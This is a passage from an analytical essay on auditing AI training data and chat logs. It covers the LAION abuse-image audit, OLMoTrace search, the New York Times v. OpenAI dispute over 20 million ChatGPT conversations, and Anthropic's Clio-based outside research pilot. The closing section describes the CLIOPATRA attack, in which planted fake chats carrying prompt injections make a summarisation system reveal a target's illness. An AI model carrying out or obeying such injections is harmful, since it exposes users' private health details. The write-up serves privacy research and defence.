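It would be better for OpenAI to run the searches and the newspapers to test them. Suppose the newspapers' experts have already found 500 articles in the data. They mix those 500, unmarked, into a list of 10,000 articles and give it to OpenAI. If OpenAI's search finds only 400 of the 500, it is probably missing about a fifth of similar articles. That estimate would be too low if the experts had found only the easy ones, such as exact copies, but it would still be far better than trusting OpenAI's search without a test. OpenAI would have to keep its search team from seeing records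 of what the experts had found, including their print requests, which could reveal which articles are the test.

Rao and Crudo suggest another shortcut, in which the data holder computes a hash for every work in the dataset and the plaintiff compares these with hashes of its own works. Nobody reads the data, and matching takes very little time. But an ordinary hash changes completely if a single character does, so a news article that lost its headline and photo captions during processing would not match the newspaper's copy. Hashing short overlapping passages would catch many of these cases but would require a much larger index. Rao and Crudo also recommend that companies keep records of what data they used, where it came from and how they filtered it. In Kadrey v. Meta, such information helped persuade the judge that the plaintiffs did not need certain raw data.

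### What free access finds

Researchers who can download a dataset avoid most of these arguments. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied online abuse, checked it for images of child sexual abuse and described the work in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*.

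Thiel could not legally collect such images, so he used the dataset's scores to select entries likely to be pornographic. He then had their links checked with PhotoDNA, a service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material, and searched for entries similar to the matches. The process found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, including the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed many of them. LAION, the German non-profit that published the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024 with 2,236 links removed.

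Nobody had to approve Thiel's question, and no opponent controlled his computer. He could also consult an outside database, which he could have done on OpenAI's isolated laptop only if someone had first agreed to bring the fingerprints in. But openness had a serious drawback, because anyone else could download the same list and follow the same links, and withdrawing the list did not remove the copies people already had.

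Searching training data can be fast if the developer prepares for it. *OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published. When a user asks the model a question, the tool highlights passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

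The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps. A corpus ten times as large would need only three or four more.

At about four bytes a token, OLMo's corpus comes to some 18 terabytes, compared with the several hundred that OpenAI described. Indexing that much data would be expensive, and an exact-match index would still miss paraphrased or altered articles. But most of the expense would come from building the index, and each search afterwards would take little computing. With 20 million works to search for, it seems much more sensible to build one good index than to have visiting consultants scan the files repeatedly.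 The published OLMo corpus poses a privacy risk that the locked room avoids, since anyone can search it for a private person's name or phone number.

### What a public summary reveals

Lawmakers have required much less disclosure. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. They must describe the sources or owners of the data, its types and purpose, and when they collected it. They must also state whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether they used synthetic data. They may give the number of data points as a range.

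The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers name the large public datasets they used and say whether they trained on users' conversations. They give the size of the training data in broad bands, and the top band for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. The most useful part for a publisher is a list of the top 10% of the domains the developer scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies may list fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

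These summaries expose almost nobody in the data, but they cannot settle a dispute like the newspapers'. If a developer scraped a million domains, it would name 100,000 of them, and a local paper with a small archive could easily be among the other 900,000. The Times would probably find its domain on the list, but it would not learn which articles the developer had copied, how many times, or for which model. It also could not check the list without seeing the data.

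## The 20 million ChatGPT conversations produced in court

The search of OpenAI's training data could show that the company had copied an article, but not that ChatGPT had repeated it to a user. Evidence of that would be in the usage logs. In May 2024, the news publishers suing OpenAI asked for all chat logs related to their content, including users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI replied that it could not easily search for them. It compresses conversations before moving them to long-term storage, and after that only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. In a later appeal, OpenAI (2025) explained that finding every chat mentioning The New York Times would mean decompressing billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed on a sample, but spent much of 2025 arguing about its size.

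On May 20, 2025, the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June. In July the publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but they eventually accepted 20 million and reserved the right to ask for more. In August they sent OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations, which they had chosen using metadata from OpenAI, without seeing any of the text. This was a sensible way to draw the sample because it prevented OpenAI from picking the most harmless chats. OpenAI then began to retrieve, decompress and de-identify the conversations.

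### How many rare events a sample catches

The publishers wanted a large sample because they expected very few conversations to be relevant to their claims. When they argued for 120 million conversations, they estimated the relevant share at 0.001% to 0.006%, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI (2025) later told the court that the publishers had conceded this figure. "Conceded" is too strong, because the publishers had used the rates to work out a sample size before anyone had searched the sample.

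The uncertainty in a measured rate depends mostly on the number of matches in the sample. If a random sample contains H matches, chance typically moves that number by about the square root of H, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√H of the measured rate. The table shows this margin for the sample sizes the two sides discussed and for the 5 million records in a similar case against Anthropic. It uses the publishers' lower estimate and the much lower rate that OpenAI's expert eventually reported.

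| Sample size | Matches expected at 0.001% | Margin of error | Matches expected at 0.00012% | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | ±28% | 6 | ±80% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% | 24 | ±40% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% | 144 | ±16% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% | 1,680 | ±5% |

At the publishers' lower estimate, 20 million conversations would contain 200 matches, enough for a decent estimate of the overall rate but not for much finer analysis. Splitting the matches among five groups of publishers and 24 months would leave an average of fewer than two per group per month, too few to show whether copying rose or fell when OpenAI changed its models.

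### Whether to search before handing over

On October 14, 2025, the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the whole sample. OpenAI refused but offered to help find the relevant conversations. The next day, the publishers went to the judge and accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement. OpenAI said the two sides had agreed on which conversations to retrieve, but not on which of them it would hand over.

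At the end of October OpenAI proposed a detailed alternative. The parties would agree on search terms and use n-gram matching, which looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in a publisher's article. OpenAI would produce the conversations that matched. It estimated that at least 99.994% of the sample would not match. For those conversations, the publishers would get only the results of classifiers, programs that label conversations by topic or type. The publishers could learn what share of chats concerned the news without reading users' questions about personal matters such as divorce.

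OpenAI argued that masking names would not make the conversations safe to share. Its process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove medical details, personal finances or confidential source code. OpenAI also cited the case of Thelma Arnold, whom the Times's own reporters had identified from AOL's search log.

OpenAI's best argument was that the court had treated the two sides unequally. The court had refused to make the Times hand over logs from ChatExplorer, the newspaper's internal chatbot tool built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI asked why those chats deserved more protection than those of ChatGPT users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and no chance to object. News Plaintiffs (2025) dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext for withholding evidence.

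OpenAI's plan would have exposed fewer people. But as with the training data, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI's search, a problem that National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) also notes. N-gram matching would have missed many of the summaries the publishers had complained about.

Spot checks would not have helped much. Suppose the sample contained 24 matches and the search missed half of them. A reviewer would have to read about 1.7 million randomly chosen rejected conversations to expect to find one of the missing 12. Planting known passages, as in the test suggested for the training data, would be far more practical, but neither side seems to have proposed it.

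### Anthropic's five million records

On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. She asked why OpenAI should be treated differently from Anthropic, which music publishers had sued in California in Concord v. Anthropic. In May 2025, a judge in that case had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of 5 million records.

OpenAI (2025) answered in a November 14 letter to Wang that Anthropic had volunteered to produce its sample, so the California judge had never weighed the users' privacy against the publishers' needs. OpenAI said it had cited the case itself, but only on sample size.

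The records also differed in kind, since Anthropic's were single prompts with their answers and OpenAI's were whole conversations. If the average ChatGPT conversation contained five exchanges, OpenAI's sample would hold 100 million exchanges, 20 times as many as Anthropic's. A whole conversation also reveals more about a person than a single exchange. OpenAI was right that Anthropic's offer settled little about OpenAI's users, but the offer did show that another AI company considered this kind of disclosure manageable.

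### Why the judges ordered all of it

On December 3, Wang refused to reconsider. She reasoned that conversations containing the publishers' work were relevant to their claims, and that all the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI argues that its use of the articles is fair use, a legal exception to copyright, partly because people use ChatGPT for many purposes unrelated to the news. The next day, she told OpenAI to give the sample to the book authors suing it as well.

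She considered the users' privacy concerns sincere but thought three safeguards were enough: the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI kept, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with it.

OpenAI objected that the small sample size was "cold comfort" to the people in it. Sampling doesn't protect a conversation that is included, but it does make it harder to connect several conversations to one person. If OpenAI held 20 billion logs and the sample was close to random, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. A heavy user with 460 conversations would have, on average, fewer than one in the sample. AOL's file, by contrast, linked all of a person's searches over three months.

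District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on January 5, 2026. He found them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on SEC v. Rajaratnam, in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped phone calls until a judge limited it to relevant calls. Stein found the privacy interest weaker here because ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI and nobody questioned its right to keep them. He also found that no law required Wang to choose the least burdensome method.

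This was a reasonable decision about what Wang was allowed to do, but it did not settle whether she had chosen the best method. People who confide in a chatbot have agreed to let one company store their words, and few would expect a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The protective order does limit the harm. OpenAI says the publishers also work under access controls designed to prevent them from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

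### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, an average of about 950 per conversation. Few conversations contain that many names and phone numbers, so the tool must have redacted many other things too. If the average conversation were 2,000 words long and all the redactions were in its text, there would be roughly one for every two words.

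News Plaintiffs quote at length from a hearing on January 15, 2026, where Wang called the number of redactions "mind boggling" and asked how each log could have more than a thousand. OpenAI said it had "augmented" its usual tool, and elsewhere described the redactions as "intentionally robust". Wang told the company that its extra layers had made the data "unusable", and that this was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

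On January 22 OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers allege that it still hid many of their names and web domains, which made searching harder. Redaction is a particular problem for news articles because they contain many names, which privacy tools are built to remove. If ChatGPT repeated 40 words of a report about a mayor and the tool masked her name in the middle, a search for 30 consecutive words would miss the passage. The redactions could therefore lower the measured rate of copying even if OpenAI had included every conversation.

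A more lenient tool would leave more personal details visible. Suppose 1 conversation in 20 contains a single identifying detail, such as a full name or phone number. The 20 million conversations would then contain a million such details, and a tool that caught 99% of them would miss 10,000. If only 1 conversation in 100 contained one, the tool would still miss 2,000. These rates are illustrative, since OpenAI has not published its tool's error rate.

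Masking more aggressively would catch some of the missed details but would also hide more harmless words. A tool that wrongly masked 1% of words would make 400 million mistakes in 20 million conversations of 2,000 words each. No setting avoids both kinds of error, so there is good reason to test a tool on a few thousand conversations and have both sides review the results before running it on 20 million. If OpenAI and the publishers had done this, they would probably have noticed the problem before December.

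### Conversations that users deleted

A sample of stored conversations leaves out those that users have deleted. At a January 2025 hearing, Wang raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete those conversations. If they did, the remaining logs would understate how often people got around the paywall.

On May 13, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. The order covered conversations that users had deliberately deleted, and OpenAI publicly attacked it as an invasion of privacy. Wang wanted to know whether the preserved conversations differed from the ones OpenAI normally kept, and she did not intend to give them to the publishers.

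OpenAI drafted a test in *[Proposed] Order Re* (2025) that would draw two random samples of 5 million rows each from American users' chats between April 14 and May 14, 2025. The first sample would include all chats, and the second would exclude deleted chats and "Temporary Chat" conversations, which OpenAI does not normally keep. OpenAI would then search the users' prompts for the publishers' names, their web domains and the word "paywall", and give the publishers only the number of hits.

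This design protects privacy very well, because the publishers never see a conversation. But it is poor at detecting the difference that concerned Wang, because it mixes the deleted chats with all the others. Suppose deleted and temporary chats make up 10% of the total and mention the publishers twice as often as the rest. If the sample without them had 500 hits, the sample of everything would have about 550, and that gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing 5 million deleted chats directly with 5 million kept ones would give about 1,000 hits against 500, a gap too large to be due to chance. The draft also searched only what users typed, so it would miss a person who pasted in half an article and asked for the rest without naming the newspaper.

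OpenAI carried out this kind of sampling under Wang's order, but the public version of the publishers' motion blacks out the results.

### Missing and substituted records

The publishers make further accusations about the logs in their July 2026 motion for sanctions. Unless marked otherwise, the next four paragraphs report their allegations, which, if true, would affect a measured rate in different ways.

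The publishers say that since the Times sued in December 2023, OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of consumer conversations, at least 24 separate times, making them unsearchable. OpenAI agrees that it compresses old logs. Compression makes a search slow and expensive, but it doesn't have to bias a sample, because OpenAI can decompress any records the sample needs. Deletion is a more serious problem, and the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had chosen not to save, and of continuing to delete logs after the May 2025 order. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang described an "ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

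OpenAI also allegedly let more than a million of the selected conversations, about 5% of the sample, be deleted before it could produce them, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402, under 4% of the sample, because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at "over two million" logs, or 10% of the sample, but the two groups do not clearly add up to that many.

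Even if the publishers' total is right, the substitutions would have a limited effect on the overall rate. Suppose that OpenAI replaced a tenth of the sample with ordinary conversations, and that the lost originals contained copied articles ten times as often as the rest. The true rate would then be 1.9 times the measured one. That would matter in a dispute over damages, but a very rare event would still be rare. The bias could be more serious for conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages to answer a question, which is how it could draw on that day's news. The publishers say the substitutions left too few of these in the sample, but their estimate of the shortfall is redacted in the public copy of the motion.

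The sample also leaves out whole products, because it covers only consumer ChatGPT. The publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying nearly all its API logs, and say OpenAI told them that it does not control its enterprise customers' logs. The consumer sample cannot be used to put a limit on how much copied text these missing logs contain. A news summariser built on OpenAI's models, for example, might produce copied text far more often than consumer ChatGPT does, or never, and the 20 million conversations would be the same either way.

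### The other 88 million

OpenAI turned out to have other searchable collections besides the sample. By June 2023, before any of the publishers had sued, it had gathered 78 million ChatGPT conversations for Project Giraffe, its work on regurgitation, and the publishers say it had already de-identified them. It also had a collection of 10 million. The publishers learned more about these collections when OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testified in January 2026, and they asked for them three days later.

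OpenAI called the request hugely burdensome and the collections unrepresentative. It also said they added nothing new, since they came from the same body of logs as the sample. On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered it to produce both collections. She also found that Monaco had not been properly prepared, and that the objections and his resulting answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). She told the two sides to agree on how to protect users, and they were to discuss this in a confidential conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026).

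These conversations date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That makes them the better place to look for articles that a model had memorised, but a poor guide to how often ChatGPT repeated articles once the filter was running. They also contain no chats in which ChatGPT used the web, according to the publishers, who still depend mainly on the 20 million for those. Combining the two collections to calculate a single rate would be a mistake, because the result would depend largely on how many conversations came from each.

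OpenAI's claims that its logs are hard to search look weaker given these collections. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content and would have to design one. The publishers say OpenAI had already built tools to do this for Project Giraffe. OpenAI's statement about the full logs may still have been accurate, because a tool for searching 78 million prepared conversations would not necessarily work on billions of compressed ones. But the publishers might not have settled for 20 million conversations if they had known that OpenAI already held a de-identified collection nearly four times as large.

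### Twenty-four matches

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial, using the sample to argue that regurgitation hardly ever happens. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim matches to the publishers' works in the 20 million conversations, or 0.00012%. The experts for the Times and the Daily News group found a rate of 0.00011%. In the authors' case, OpenAI put the share of logs that repeated text from their books at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

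The 24 matches are far fewer than the 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations that the publishers' earlier rates implied. A conversation can be relevant without containing a verbatim copy, but the gap is still striking. The low rates also help OpenAI because the publishers' own experts found them.

OpenAI attributes one of those rates, 0.000002%, to the expert for The Intercept, an online news outlet. In a sample of 20 million, that would be 0.4 of a conversation, so the expert must have divided by a larger number, perhaps the number of individual messages or a total that included the other 88 million conversations. This rate should not be compared directly with rates that have a different denominator.

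Even at a rate of 0.00012%, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 verbatim matches. OpenAI reports that the longest matches are 29 and 43 words, and argues that copying this rare and this short cannot hurt the market for the articles. The total number of matches would matter more if a court were counting individual acts of copying.

Both sides also deliberately tried to make the models regurgitate text. According to OpenAI, experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis, an online publisher, used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. Such tests show what a model can be made to do, but the logs are better evidence of what users actually received, so it matters a great deal whether the sample is sound.

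### The request for sanctions

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations for any purpose. They also want it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation, or would have if OpenAI had produced them properly. They want the court to forbid OpenAI from disputing that finding and to instruct the jury accordingly. Steven Lieberman, who represents the Daily News and its sister papers, accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

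Mealey's reported that OpenAI opposed the motion in August 2026 and defended its conduct as routine. No ruling appears to be public, and OpenAI's list of developments in the lawsuit, which runs to October 30, 2026, does not mention one.

The request to bar OpenAI from using the sample is easier to justify. If OpenAI lost or replaced records that it had been ordered to keep, it should not be able to present the rest as representative. A finding of "substantial and systematic" copying would need more support. The lost conversations might have contained a much higher proportion of copied articles than the surviving ones, or about the same proportion, and nobody can now check.

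## Outside studies of Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 750,000 conversations with Claude without showing them any of the conversations. The groups wrote questions, a model answered them for each conversation, and the groups received counts and short descriptions of the answers. Anthropic originally built the system for its own staff under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. It is unusual among aggregate-only query systems because its descriptions can reveal uses of Claude that nobody thought to ask about.

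### From a conversation to a count

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. An analyst starts with a question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done or how many messages it contains. Ordinary software can answer a few such questions, like the message count, but most need a language model.

An invented user, Owen Pryce, owns a bakery with eight employees in a small Welsh village. An inspector has closed his kitchen because of mice, and he asks Claude to help him appeal. He also mentions that his wife is in hospital.

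1. *Extraction.* A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers the analyst's question in a sentence, with instructions to leave out private details. It might write: "The user wants help appealing against the closure of a food business."
2. *Clustering.* Another model turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts sentences with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts all the sentences into a chosen number of groups. It guesses a centre for each group, assigns every sentence to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its sentences, and repeats. Pryce's sentence ends up with 139 others about disputes with inspectors and licensing offices.
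3. *Minimum size.* The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If the minimum is 50 of each, Pryce's cluster probably survives.
4. *Summary.* A larger model reads a sample of the cluster's sentences, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private.
5. *Grading.* A last model grades the description for privacy from 1 to 5. A 1 could single out a person, a 2 could identify a particular organisation, and a 3 narrows the field to a few thousand people. The system removes anything graded 1 or 2, so a description that named the bakery should not get through.

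The analyst sees a title such as "Appeal against decisions by local regulators", a description and a count of 140 conversations, and can also see how those conversations divide on other questions, such as language or length. The study no longer includes Pryce's wife. This protects her privacy, but a count of people asking for help during a family illness would miss him. Each conversation goes into only one cluster per question, though Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

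All this was cheap even in 2024, when Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at about $49.

### The first tests of accuracy and privacy

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. The system assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. It did about as well in Arabic, which the masking tool used on ShareChat could not handle. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second artificial set, about subjects such as making illegal drugs. The researchers thought this was partly because Claude was evasive about such material. The lower accuracy is a drawback for safety auditors, who would most want to count misuse.

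Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the model's summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations and left out some of the user's requests.

To test privacy, the researchers had a model grade a sample of 5,000 real conversations at successive stages of processing, with lower scores meaning less privacy. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% after extraction, and no cluster description scored below 4. The researchers also checked the grader on 1,237 descriptions, after adding invented private details to about half of them. It was right 98% of the time.

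These are good results for ordinary use, but nobody in the tests was trying to make the system leak. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledged that the system cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy grading, and a few authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Outsiders get the version that hides small clusters, so they have much less information than Anthropic's own investigators.

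### The terms of the 2026 pilot

Anthropic (2026) believes the pilot produced the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data by outside researchers. The pilot began in February 2026 with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already knew them and trusted them to tolerate the flaws of a pilot.

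The table gives each group's sample and the share of its open-ended clusters that Anthropic removed or edited, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

| Group | Sample | Subject | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
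| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 1.8% | 2.96% |

All the conversations were from April and May 2026 and came from consumer plans. Anthropic left out its business and API customers, as OpenAI does in its public statistics. Anthropic also limited the sample from Claude Code, its coding agent, to users who let the company train on their data.

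The groups could ask any question that a model could answer by reading one conversation at a time. They could not follow a person across conversations, because each study drew a fresh random sample. Anthropic staff helped them phrase their questions, and the company's lawyers and privacy team reviewed the final versions. The groups tested their questions on WildChat before Anthropic ran them on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it with the groups.

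By contract, Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, its confidential information, and information that would help people break its rules. The researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their draft reports and says these concerned how the reports described the system's methods.

These terms protect the researchers' freedom to publish better than their access to data. Anthropic drew the samples, ran the models, paid for the runs and had the final say on which clusters to release. It told the groups why it had changed or removed any cluster, and it has published the exact outputs they received, so others can at least redo the analysis from those outputs.

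The Stanford group and Anthropic describe the removals differently. The group's paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations because they broke its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters about misuse and withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Anyone using the Stanford data to study misuse would need to know which account is right. If Anthropic's is, the data still shows most of the misuse people attempted, but not how they got around the safeguards.

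### What the three groups found

The Stanford group received answers to 17 questions, sorted into 891 clusters. One question was how much was at stake in each task. The model rated 56% of tasks as "consequential" or "high-stakes", and the riskiest work was concentrated in legal and financial advice. Conversations about high-stakes tasks lasted about 12 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones.

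Anthropic's announcement wrongly described the 56% as "over half of Claude conversations". The model found no task to rate in 34% of conversations, so the correct share is 56% of the remaining 66%, or about 37% of all conversations. The threshold for "consequential" was also fairly low, since the instructions included a carefully worded email to a client as an example.

Shao and colleagues also found that the user directed the work in 72% of conversations, while Claude did most of it alone in 18%. When the task was a slide presentation, Claude did most of the work alone in nearly 59% of conversations. These figures come from chatbot conversations and would probably be very different for Claude Code, where people hand over whole tasks. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those.

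The other two groups had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot in August 2026. The Oxford researchers found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. This pattern can't show whether Claude or the user set the tone, because a cheerful user may also bring out a warmer reply.

METR compared how long tasks took with Claude to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without it, and found that newer models seemed to save significantly more time. If Claude estimates that a one-hour job would have taken four hours unaided, the time savings factor is four. The factor therefore depends on Claude's estimate of a time that nobody observed. METR tested such estimates on tasks from an earlier study, where it knew how long developers had taken, and found that the estimates were correlated with the actual times.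 But they could be correlated even if every estimate were twice as high as it should be, and the savings factor would then also be twice as high as it should be.

### What nobody outside could check

The Stanford group could not measure how accurately the model answered questions about Claude conversations. For each question, they labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's answers. At first these matched only 56% of the time. The researchers reworded the questions until the model's answers matched their labels on all ten conversations.

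Ten conversations is a very small test, and the researchers had used the same ten to improve the wording. Even on ten new conversations, a model that was right only 74% of the time would get a perfect score about once in 20 attempts. Errors matter most for uncommon labels. For example, the model judged 7.8% of all conversations to involve a high-stakes task. If it caught every real case but also mislabelled 4% of the rest, the true figure would be about 4%.

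WildChat's skew towards casual use also made it poorly suited to testing questions meant for Claude conversations. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Its own staff deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because each new attempt on real data would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected bad wording had distorted the answers.

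Anthropic's guidance for reading the clusters warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial. The instructions for writing descriptions also favour naming harms clearly, so ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". Running the system twice on the same data produces different clusters, so a cluster's size is a weak guide to how common something is. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting and open-ended clusters for learning what each category contains.

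It also warns against citing the 2024 accuracy figures for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, because the tests covered only topics. This warning applies to nearly all of the Oxford group's questions. Warmth and frustration are harder to judge than a conversation's topic, and the published figures don't show how much harder.

People with access to the underlying records can do more to check the labels. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier study of its own staff's transcripts, a researcher read 100 messages that the software had labelled as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and overlaps with METR's pilot study. It checked its labels against telemetry, the technical records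 that software keeps automatically.

A review room could close much of this gap. An outside researcher could read 400 randomly chosen conversations at Anthropic's offices and label them by hand, which would measure the accuracy of the model's labels to within about five percentage points. Only the error rates would need to leave the room. One supervised stranger would see 400 people's conversations, which is a real loss of privacy, but Anthropic's own staff read 200 for the same purpose in 2024. To check that Anthropic had drawn the sample fairly, the researcher would also need to watch the draw or choose the random numbers.

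### The privacy audit

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic gave them to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The lab had two weeks to try to identify users or otherwise break the privacy rules, with $1,000 of Claude credits and an offer of more.

Anthropic's threat model, a document describing the attacks that the system should withstand, counts four outcomes as harms:

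- linking a named person to their use of Claude
- learning something sensitive about an identifiable person
- learning something about a small group, such as one local congregation
- linking an organisation to an activity it has not made public

The imagined attacker is a competent outsider who knows how the system works and can use web search and the best available AI models. This assumption is sensible because AI agents cheaply identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews.

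The lab did not identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a harm, since many unrelated people used the project. It still plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases.

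The audit is decent evidence that a reader of these clusters cannot identify the people in them. A description of 140 appeals to regulators offers far less to search for than an interview about one scientist's dissertation. But the auditors worked only from finished clusters, so they could not try an attack that involves adding their own conversations to the data beforehand. Anthropic had dismissed that kind of attack as impractical.

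### Filling the cluster with fakes

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried that attack on a local copy of Clio that they built from its published description. They wanted to learn which illness a particular person had discussed with the chatbot.

The minimum cluster size is supposed to prevent this by hiding each person among many others. Suppose the minimum is 50 and the attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker opens some accounts and plants 49 chats that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the target's chat falls into the same cluster, the cluster reaches 50 chats and the system publishes a description. Otherwise, the cluster stays at 49 and the system drops it.

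The attacker wrote the other 49 chats, so when the cluster meets the 50-chat minimum and appears, it reveals that the target's chat is in it. Any illness in the description that was not in the attacker's chats almost certainly came from the target. A stranger with very similar symptoms could have joined the cluster instead, but this is unlikely in a small dataset. The minimum protects people only if the 50 chats come from 50 different people. Requiring separate accounts or raising the minimum to 500 makes the attacker do more work, but the same method works with 499 fake chats.

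The planted chats also contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text that a model may follow as if they were instructions. These are meant to make the system keep the identifying details and mention the illness in the description.

The researchers mixed chats from 100 artificial patients with real ones from WildChat. The attacker could decline to guess when no suitable cluster appeared. The table shows how often the attacker named an illness, for copies of Clio built with different models.

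| Models running the copy | Chats in the dataset | Symptoms the attacker knew | Targets whose illness the attacker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1,000 | 1 | 65% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 5 | 26% |
| Claude | 10,000 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% |

Of these answers, 98.4% were correct in the Qwen row and all were correct in the Claude rows. The attack is serious because its answers are so reliable. A language model guessing from only age, gender and one symptom was right about 22% of the time, and it could not identify which of its guesses were correct.

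The headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, a family of Chinese models that Anthropic didn't design the system's instructions for. The Claude figures are a better guide to Anthropic Insights, but even they may be too high, because the copy used Claude Haiku 3, a 2024 model, to read the chats. The Stanford group's trial runs used the newer Haiku 4.5, which may be better at ignoring planted instructions. The attack also became much less effective as the dataset grew, and the pilot's samples were two and a half times the size of the largest dataset tested.

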